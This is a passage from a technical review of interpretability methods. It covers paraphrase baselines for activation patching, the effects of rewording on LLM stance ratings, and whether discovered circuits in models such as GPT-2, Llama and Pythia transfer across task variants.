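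Asking the same question several times is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not significant when compared with paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

To check that the method was not too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, and every measure detected the effect. When they made the patient a year older, four of the five measures detected no effect in the 8B model, and the fifth detected a barely significant one.

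A more important limitation of the paired test is that it compares only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose a model is undecided between "yes" and "no". Changing the race in every prompt raises the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no") by 1, while paraphrases raise it by 1 in half the prompts and lower it by 1 in the other half. The divergences are the same size, so the average Δ is zero, even though the race edit always favours "yes" and the paraphrases favour neither answer overall.

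This affects how to read their results on DiscrimEval, which tests for discrimination in decisions about people. In the 70B Llama model, changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 changes of gender, race or age altered the output significantly more than a paraphrase did, but these changes could still have pushed the output consistently in one direction.

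A directional test can detect such a push. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models biographies of professors and nurses and measured logit("Professor") − logit("Nurse"), using the letters of the two options. They fitted

change relative to the paraphrase = β · d + error

where d is 1 when the swap makes the person female and −1 when it makes the person male. In 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model, so making someone female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. This multiplies the odds by about 0.6, which is a clear bias. Yet gender swaps changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model was usually far from undecided.

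The measures differed in a similar way in simulations, where Yang and colleagues added random shifts to the models' real outputs and checked how often each measure detected them. JSD and KL detected moderate shifts reliably in some conditions, while the rate of changed answers and two measures of agreement had detection rates close to the 5% expected by chance. On a question to which the 8B model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, the measures of agreement never detected a shift.

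Yang and colleagues measured the model's answers and probabilities but did not examine its activations, so they have not shown that any published circuit results from a compound edit. They also warn that a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high and the test too strict.

### Applying the baseline to activation patching

The same comparison could be made for patching, although this is an inference from the method rather than something Yang and colleagues tested. For each original prompt, the researcher would write a counterfactual and a paraphrase, both of the same length as the original. The researcher would then noise the same component twice, once with its activation from each, and calculate

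excess effect = |change in LD from the counterfactual| − |change in LD from the paraphrase|

Suppose the logit difference (LD) is 4 on the original prompt. Patching one head with its counterfactual activation lowers the LD to 2.5, while patching it with its paraphrase activation lowers the LD to 3.9, so the excess effect is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. For another head, the LD falls to 3.4 and 3.5, so the excess effect is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An ordinary patching experiment would give the second head an effect of 0.6, but a harmless rewording would produce 0.5 of that. The paired test would show whether the average excess across prompts could be due to chance.

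Raw changes in LD are better here than the scaled patching effect, because scaling divides by a gap that is almost zero for a good paraphrase. Raw changes also keep their sign, so the researcher can average the signed changes for each component and compare them to find components that push consistently in one direction.

The paraphrase has to come early enough in the sentence to affect the activation under study. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing "gave" to "handed" cannot affect the activations at the second "John", which depend only on that word and the words before it. A patch there would have no effect, so the head would pass the test automatically. Changing "store" to "shop" avoids this problem.

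Names are harder to reword because they have no synonyms. Replacing "John" with "Tom" throughout keeps the repetition and the answer the same, so it can serve as a control for both. It is not a neutral rewording, because it also changes the name information that some heads in this circuit use.

Some patching studies already control for the more general effects of disturbing an activation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model has settled on a rhyme before it writes the line. Copying an activation from a prompt with a different rhyme word made the model use the new rhyme up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. These peaks come from a single pair of prompts, whose rhyme words were "fright" and "fear". Replacing the activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated prompt almost never produced the new rhyme.

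*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used a similar check, with 50 control patches per model that took activations from a different test item. Patches from the same item restored the behaviour almost fully or overshot full restoration, while the controls made it worse on average. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares an intervention in a vision model with other disturbances of the same size at the same place.

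Such controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but they do not separate the properties that change together in the targeted edit. "Fright" and "fear" differ in sound, spelling and meaning, so the patch could carry any of these or the whole word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists patching correlated variables together as one of the method's main risks.

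### The effect of grammar alone

Even a rewording that keeps the content can change what a model answers. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models to rate their agreement with 239 political statements from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the statements in six ways, as far as each allowed it. Four rewrites kept the meaning:

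- Passive: "organizers should request a certificate" becomes "a certificate should be requested by organizers".
- It-cleft: "It is the certificate that organizers should request".
- Wh-cleft: "What organizers should request is a certificate".
- Support verb: "request" becomes "make a request for".

The other two reversed the meaning, either with "not" or with an opposite word, such as "unable" for "able". The table gives the typical shift in points on the scale, calculated from the variances Huang and colleagues report.

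| Rewrite | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support verb | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| It-cleft | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Negation | 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Opposite word | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 1.03 |

In every model, an it-cleft moved the rating more than half as far as a negation did. A researcher who saw only the 1.74-point shift from negation in Gemma-3-4B might attribute all of it to the reversed meaning, when a change of grammar alone can account for 1.23 points. The researcher cannot simply subtract one figure from the other, because the rewordings may push the rating up for some statements and down for others.

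Some of the rewrites are also not perfectly neutral. "It is the certificate that organizers should request" implies that they should not request something else, and some rewrites are awkward. Huang and colleagues checked every statement by hand but acknowledge that small changes of meaning may remain.

They also patched activations from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one, which comes close to the baseline described above. The rewrites change the length of the prompt, so they patched only the last token. They measured how far the patch moved the ratings back:

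restoration = 1 − (distance from the original ratings after the patch) / (distance before the patch)

The distance is the amount of probability that must move along the scale, multiplied by how far it moves. The complete output of the middle and late layers restored the original ratings best, both for rewrites that kept the meaning and for those that reversed it. Huang and colleagues conclude that once a rewrite changes the judgement, much the same mechanism carries the change to the final score.

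That is plausible, but the experiment would almost certainly have found the same thing in the last layers anyway, because copying the last token's activation there also copies the answer, whatever caused the shift. The score also divides by the size of the shift, so a small effect of grammar can score as high as a large effect of meaning. Few types of neutral rewrite changed the answer often enough to study, so the comparison uses only three types in Gemma-3-4B and one in Qwen3-4B.

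With ordinary counterfactuals, a strong effect at the last token is poor evidence that a layer handles the intended variable. Patching earlier tokens and single components, with a paraphrase for comparison, would be more informative.

### The same layout with a different question

Researchers can also test a compound edit by keeping the prompt's layout and changing the task. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models which emotion a short description expressed. The prompt gave two worked examples, such as "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness", then a new description and the cue "Answer:". They copied the last-token activations from a run on a description of one emotion into a run on a description of another, and checked whether the answer changed to match the first emotion.

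In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, this worked best for attention outputs in layers 9 to 11. But these descriptions came from real people and differed in nearly every word, so those layers might have mattered only because the last token collects information there in any prompt with examples and a cue.

Tak and colleagues changed the question to "What is the first word in the following contexts?" and kept the rest of the layout, so the answer to "My dog died last week" became "My". When they repeated the patching on 200 pairs, the attention outputs in the final layers mattered most, and the effect was less clearly confined to particular layers.

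This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the layout alone makes layers 9 to 11 important. If it did, those layers should also have been the most important for finding the first word. But besides the question, the control also changes the answers in the examples, from names of emotions to words copied from the text, and the model has to copy a word by its position instead of judging what the description means. The result therefore does not show whether layers 9 to 11 handle emotions specifically or any judgement about meaning.

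A closer control would ask for the topic of each description, with answers such as "family" and "work", so that the model would again have to choose a category based on the meaning. If patching still worked best in layers 9 to 11, those layers would probably have a more general role. Tak and colleagues ran their control only in this small model, although they found the pattern for emotions in all ten models they studied.

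They also tried four versions of the emotion prompt and different numbers of examples, and the middle layers remained the most important. One version left out the question. This reduces the risk that the result comes from the question's wording, but all four versions kept the labels "Context" and "Answer".

### Answers that remain in the prompt

The unchanged words are sometimes enough to predict the answer. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, replacing "Peace" with "Physics" still leaves "Prize" as the natural next word, because "Nobel" is enough to predict it. Noising a component that reads "Peace" would then have little effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the component didn't contribute to the answer.

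Medical prompts can reveal a patient's gender in the same way. Changing "he" to "she" does not conceal it if the description also mentions prostate cancer. MedPerturb avoids this by leaving out questions about conditions that affect only one gender.

The check is to replace the operative word with a vague one and see whether the model can still give the original answer. In the patient example, this would mean replacing every gendered word with "the patient" and asking for the gender. If the model still answers correctly much more often than chance, something else in the prompt carries the information, and the edit has to change that too. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example that uses random noise instead of new words. The model could recover the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in the original factual-recall experiments.

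### Replacements that make nonsense

Replacing "Peace" with a random word avoids that leak but creates another problem. "Nobel carpet" no longer leads the model to predict "Prize", but it is also a phrase that nobody writes. Changing "he" to "she" in the description of prostate cancer causes the same problem. Some components may then respond to the contradiction instead of the missing information.

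A language model's probabilities give a rough measure of how strange a sentence is. The researcher can compare the average log-probability of the words that follow the replaced word in the original and edited prompts. It is best to leave out the replaced word itself, since a rare word can be unlikely and still make sense. If the later words become much less likely, the replacement may not fit. But the edit may instead have removed information that made those words predictable, so the researcher still has to read the sentences.

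A second control is to make the sentence odd without changing the answer. For example, "The singing Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should still lead to "Paris". A component that responds as strongly to "singing" as to a different landmark probably does not represent the location. The comparison prompt needs an ordinary adjective, such as "famous", in the same place so that both prompts have the same length.

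### Neutral words that set a new task

Removing one task from a prompt without introducing another is difficult. To find the components that produce an opposite in "The opposite of 'small' is", a researcher might replace "opposite" with "length". But "The length of 'small' is" also has an answer, five letters. Noising with this prompt would bring in activations from components that count letters, and their effect could be mistaken for the effect of removing the original task. Using "meaning" instead would introduce the task of defining "small".

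The model's predictions on the counterfactual usually show whether the replacement word has set a new task. If most of the probability goes to "five", it has. A spread over many unrelated words suggests that it has not, but this is weak evidence, because the new task could be to give a definition, which can begin in many ways.

It therefore helps to use several replacements, such as "length", "meaning" and "spelling", which set different tasks but all remove the request for an opposite. A component that matters with only one of them may be responding to the new task. One that matters with all three is more likely to be involved in producing the opposite, but it may instead be responding to another difference that the replacements share, since all three tasks concern the word "small" itself, while "opposite" requires a different word. Adding "synonym" would help, because it also requires a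 different word.

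## Whether the result holds for other words and other sentences

A paraphrase baseline checks that an edit has more effect than a rewording would, but all the prompts may still follow the same pattern. Suppose every sentence has the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with the recipient always named first. A component that copies the first name in the sentence would get every answer right without detecting that "John" is repeated, and patching would correctly show that the component matters. But the result would only describe how the model handles this template, rather than how it identifies a recipient in general. Reversing the opening to "When John and Mary" tests whether the component is just copying the first name, because the answer is still "Mary" but the first name is now "John".

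A researcher can test whether a circuit generalizes by finding it on one version of a task, then running it on the same task with a different sentence or vocabulary. If it fails there, at least part of it was probably specific to the first version.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied this test to GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They used the name task, addition, the continuation of a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects in lettered boxes, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to say what one of the boxes holds. They wrote 32 versions of these tasks and compared only versions that differ in one respect:

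| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Three people instead of two; eight boxes instead of two |
| Grammar or order | Passive instead of active; a question about the eighth box instead of the first |
| Vocabulary | "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names; coloured boxes instead of lettered ones |

For each version, they found a circuit using 600 prompts with matched counterfactuals. In most of the name prompts, for example, they replaced the second "John" with a random name. They used EAP-IG, a form of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual and the original, and kept the top 5% of edges. They then ran each circuit on 200 test prompts from the other version. They scaled faithfulness so that 1 matches the full model's logit difference (LD) and 0 matches the result with counterfactual activations alone, though scores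 can exceed 1.

The measure of failure compares two circuits on the same prompts:

shortfall from A to B = (faithfulness of B's circuit on B) − (faithfulness of A's circuit on B)

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was too large for chance differences between samples of test prompts to explain. The threshold was typically about 0.06.

The largest failures came from entity binding with eight boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, which is 0.66 below the 0.93 scored by the eighth box's own circuit. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own questions, but its table gives 0.80.) The circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first, so there was no shortfall in that direction.

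One-way transfer of this kind was the most common result:

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The table counts a pair of versions once for each model that can do the task. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of them reuse the same circuits, so the totals mostly describe that task and don't estimate how often circuits transfer in general.

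The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The shortfalls below are in hundredths of a point of faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined.

| Model | Version A | Version B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | Letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 |
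| Qwen2.5 7B | Names | Letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Names | Letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Three people | Two people, extra sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Third box | Eighth box | 53.8 | 12.1 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fourth box | Eighth box | 30.1 | 5.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | First box | Eighth box | 39.0 | 18.1 | 0.45 |

Some of these failures are marginal. The shortfall of 5.9, for example, only just exceeds its threshold of 5.3. The thresholds also account only for variation from the choice of test prompts, because Rai and colleagues kept each circuit fixed when they estimated them. Finding the circuits again on new prompts would add variation, which could plausibly explain a shortfall of 5.9 but hardly one of 54.

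The change from names to letters failed in all three models, which makes it the most consistent result. But this change affects more than the vocabulary. The new sentence is about "Person X" and "Person Y" and ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person", so the last word has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. The model could get partway to the answer by looking up what followed "Person" before, which it cannot do with ordinary names.

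### Changing the grammar

The name task also has versions that change the order of the names or use the passive. These are the scores in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Tested on Mary first | Tested on John first | Tested on passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| John first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The circuit from sentences that name John first does nearly as well on Mary-first sentences as their own circuit does, but the reverse is not true. Researchers who studied only one order would therefore draw different conclusions about how well the circuit generalizes, depending on which order they chose.

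In the passive column, the passive sentences' own circuit scores only 0.52, well below the 0.85 of the John-first circuit. The Mary-first circuit passes with 0.49 because the standard is so low, which makes this weaker evidence of transfer than matching a good circuit would be.

In Llama, changing the sentences to the passive made little difference. On passive sentences, the Mary-first circuit scored 0.85 and the passive circuit scored 0.88. On Mary-first sentences, the Mary-first circuit scored 0.85 and the passive circuit scored 0.94.

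The passive sentence ends "John was given a drink by", and the answer is still "Mary". Rai and colleagues say that this version preserves the roles of giver and recipient, but their example reverses them, because Mary now gives the drink. A circuit that works on both sentences is therefore not identifying the recipient, and may only be finding the name that does not repeat, as Wang and colleagues proposed.

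In Llama, circuits transferred nearly perfectly between three phrasings of an addition problem: "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?" Circuits found on one phrasing scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on the others. But each counterfactual was another addition problem in the same phrasing, which cancels the contribution of whatever recognises "sum" or "plus" as a request to add. The result suggests that the model handles the numbers in the same way in all three questions, but it cannot show whether the model recognises the operation in the same way.

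### One circuit that joins two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues show why mixing several versions in one dataset is not enough to solve the problem, even though the circuit then has to work for all of them. They searched for a circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, and compared it with circuits found on each task alone. All three circuits contain 5% of Llama's edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
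|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit consists of two mechanisms side by side, which can't be detected from its faithfulness.

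This happens because the search ranks edges by their mean estimated effect across all prompts. Suppose half the prompts are addition and half are entity binding. If one edge has an effect of 10 on addition and 0 on entity binding, and another has the reverse, both average 5 and rank above an edge with an effect of 4 on every prompt. The circuit then fills up with edges that each matter to only half of the dataset.

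A circuit can include a mechanism that less than half of the dataset uses, but not always. In one of Rai and colleagues' mixtures of names and repeated sequences for GPT-2 small, names made up only 30% of the data, yet the resulting circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on names alone. With ordinary edge attribution patching, however, the circuit for the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

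Their remedy is to sort the prompts before averaging:

1. Estimate the effect of every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Compress these marks into 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Put prompts with similar numbers in the same group.
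5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

On a mixture of names and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also mostly separated the two versions in each of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups.

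Prompts with different wording may produce different marks even when the model processes them the same way, so besides sorting the prompts correctly, the method has to find circuits that behave differently. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different versions, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a clear split like this in two pairs. For the pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method did not consistently find more structure than random groups did. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups within a task themselves, because the automatic choice split the prompts too finely. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

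### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error, in which a researcher finds two circuits and wrongly concludes that there are two mechanisms. They used a copying task whose rule is the same whatever the words are. The prompt gives five random words and a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The counterfactual removes the repetition by replacing the repeated five with other random words.

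One experiment varied only how common the words were in the training data. Four frequency bands each contained 703 lower-case words with the same spread of lengths, and a control sample drew from all four in natural proportions. The circuits were found with ACDC, which removes an edge if replacing its value with the one from the counterfactual prompt barely changes the output. Three samples for each of the five conditions, in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), gave 75 circuits.

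In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, while two from different bands had 0.366. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and it appeared in every model. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands also appears when the search is repeated with new words from the same band. A researcher with only one circuit per band could not have seen this, and might have concluded from the 0.366 overlap that rare and common words use largely separate mechanisms.

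To test whether the remaining differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges that all five conditions shared. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Gain on its own condition | Gain on the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 30.4 points | 28.2 points | 93% |
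| Pythia 410M | 45.0 points | 43.4 points | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 51.3 points | 48.5 points | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.6 points | 73.3 points | 97% |

Edges found only with rare words helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones, which suggests that they don't perform a computation specific to rare words. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points, so the gains were not just due to having a larger circuit. Only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three of its samples. This is probably because the model has several workable routes and small differences between samples determine which ones the search keeps.

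The way a circuit is scored can hide a failure to transfer. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, even edges that the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 85 percentage points. With such lenient scoring, almost any circuit that includes the right components would seem to transfer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the state at the last token between prompts from different bands, and the answer followed the copied state as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This adds little evidence, because copying worked best in layers near the end of the model, where copying the state may simply copy the answer.

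### A control with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it is able to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. The model must either find the last word's earlier occurrence and copy the word after it, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different answers.

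Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. This showed, before the search for circuits began, that the two rules used different components.

In these six models, the procedure found both kinds of difference. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, with an average ratio of −0.06. So the method can detect mechanisms that are this clearly separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that a trained language model in which two mechanisms overlap or compete would be a harder case.

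They also repeated the main test on subject–verb agreement. The prompts place a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Across the three bands with matched word lengths, the ratio was between 94% and 99%. One of the five models showed a reliable advantage of 1.9 percentage points on the condition its circuit came from.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found consistent agreement circuits for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, including a direction for grammatical number that works in both languages. They examined one model and searched once per language, so their work does not show how much the circuits would vary across repeated searches.

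The negative result on frequency has limits. The copying experiment could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so the test could not detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. And using rarer or more common words may be a mild change compared with changing the grammar or the number of boxes.

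### What failed transfer adds

The two studies are compatible. Rai and colleagues changed the sentence and often found that circuits failed to transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were and found that the circuits performed nearly the same function. Both found circuits with different edges, so different edges alone do not show that the mechanisms differ.

The addition results of Rai and colleagues show the same thing within one study. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an overlap of only 0.35, lower than six of the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. Yet the equation circuit scored 1.00 on the question prompts, where the question circuit itself scored 0.97, and the question circuit scored 0.90 on the equation prompts, where the equation circuit scored 0.93. Across all 136 pairs, the median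 overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

One-way transfer is ambiguous because it can occur even when the model handles the common part of two tasks identically. Suppose one version of a task needs components A and B, and a harder version needs A, B and C. The circuit for the harder version works on both, but the circuit for the easier version works only on its own. The copying task shows a similar asymmetry even though its rule never changes. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer word bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words kept more edges.

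Size cannot explain the 86 one-way results in the same way, because Rai and colleagues kept 5% of the edges every time. But a fixed size has its own effect. If an easy version needs fewer than 5% of the edges, the rest of its circuit may be edges of little use elsewhere, while a harder version may need more than 5%.

Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of different mechanisms, provided that each circuit works well on its own prompts and the failure is large. The evidence would be stronger still if the failure recurred with circuits found again on new samples. On the copying task, a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. If circuits for entity binding are equally stable, chance variation in the search does not explain the large shortfalls there. Whether they are equally stable is uncertain,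 because the two studies used different search methods, and one measured accuracy while the other measured LD.

Even when circuits transfer in both directions, the model may use a different mechanism for each kind of prompt. The circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding, for example, works on both tasks because it contains what each task needs. A researcher who finds that a circuit transfers still has to check whether the same edges are active on both kinds of prompt.

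### The name circuit with extra repetitions

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats Mary's name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts. One version inserted "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store, and a longer one also added "Mary sat on a bench." Both names are repeated in these prompts, so if the circuit discards every repeated name, it should have no name left to output.

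| Extra mentions of Mary | LD of the full model | LD of the original circuit | LD after adding connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| One | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse on the task but still favoured "Mary". Its logit difference (LD) of 2.12 means that "Mary" was about eight times as probable as "John". The circuit's LD hardly changed, and with two extra mentions it was 2.6 times the model's.

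Nainani and colleagues traced this to the evaluation. The original sentences had no second "Mary", so the circuit contains no connection from the second "Mary" position to the heads that detect repetition. The evaluation replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, so those heads received information about John's repetition but not Mary's. The circuit suppressed John and got the right answer only because the evaluation had removed the information that makes the new prompts difficult. They call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

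Restoring the missing connections brought the circuit's behavior much closer to the model's. This added 10 connections to the original 110 for prompts with one extra mention, and 20 for prompts with two. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the search with path patching, they found all 26 original heads and no new ones. The extended circuits' LD was too low instead of too high, at a little under 80% of the model's, so they are still incomplete.

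The set of heads therefore generalised better than the description of what they do. The rule "discard every repeated name" cannot explain why the model still prefers Mary when both names repeat. The heads that direct attention away from a name partly explain this preference. In the full model, L8H6 divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but L7H3 and L7H9 attended mostly to "John". Both the model and the circuit also did better when Mary came first, and L2H2 tended to attend to whichever name appeared first. How the model decides which repetition to act on remains unclear.

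One of Rai and colleagues' versions is almost the same prompt, with "Mary was talking on the phone" as the extra sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary name sentences scored 0.61 on this version, slightly above the 0.56 scored by the version's own circuit. This supports the idea that the model reuses its usual components. In Llama, the ordinary circuit scored 0.83 and the version's own circuit scored 0.98, so the same conclusion may not hold for other models.

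Adding a sentence that repeats Mary's name also lengthens the prompt and says something about her, and either change might affect the prediction. A closer comparison puts the repeated name in a place name, matching a trip to "Mary Park" with a trip to "Cedar Park". In an informal test of 128 such pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered LD by only 0.23 on average, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The heads that detect repetition responded strongly to the park's name, but most of the heads that suppress a name still attended to the second "John". This suggests that detecting a repeated name is not enough to make the model reject it, though the test involved no patching and so cannot show why those heads kept attending to "John".

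### Circuits for single prompts

All these experiments average over many prompts, which can hide failures on particular kinds of sentence. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the name circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) avoided averaging over prompts by tracing each one separately, using the name task in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B. They followed the flow of information through the attention heads in a single run instead of patching. The resulting circuits fell into recurring families, and different templates tended to produce different circuits. The templates differed in structure as well as wording, for example in the order of the names.

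Franco and colleagues also found that a name mover head can receive quite different internal signals in different templates while still copying a name. Counting shared heads would not reveal this difference, because the same head appears in both circuits. The reverse happened on the copying task, where different edges performed the same function.

They did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so some of the families may be different ways of reaching the same result, like the circuits for rare and common words, and others may be separate mechanisms. Running each family's circuit on the other families' prompts would help distinguish these two cases.
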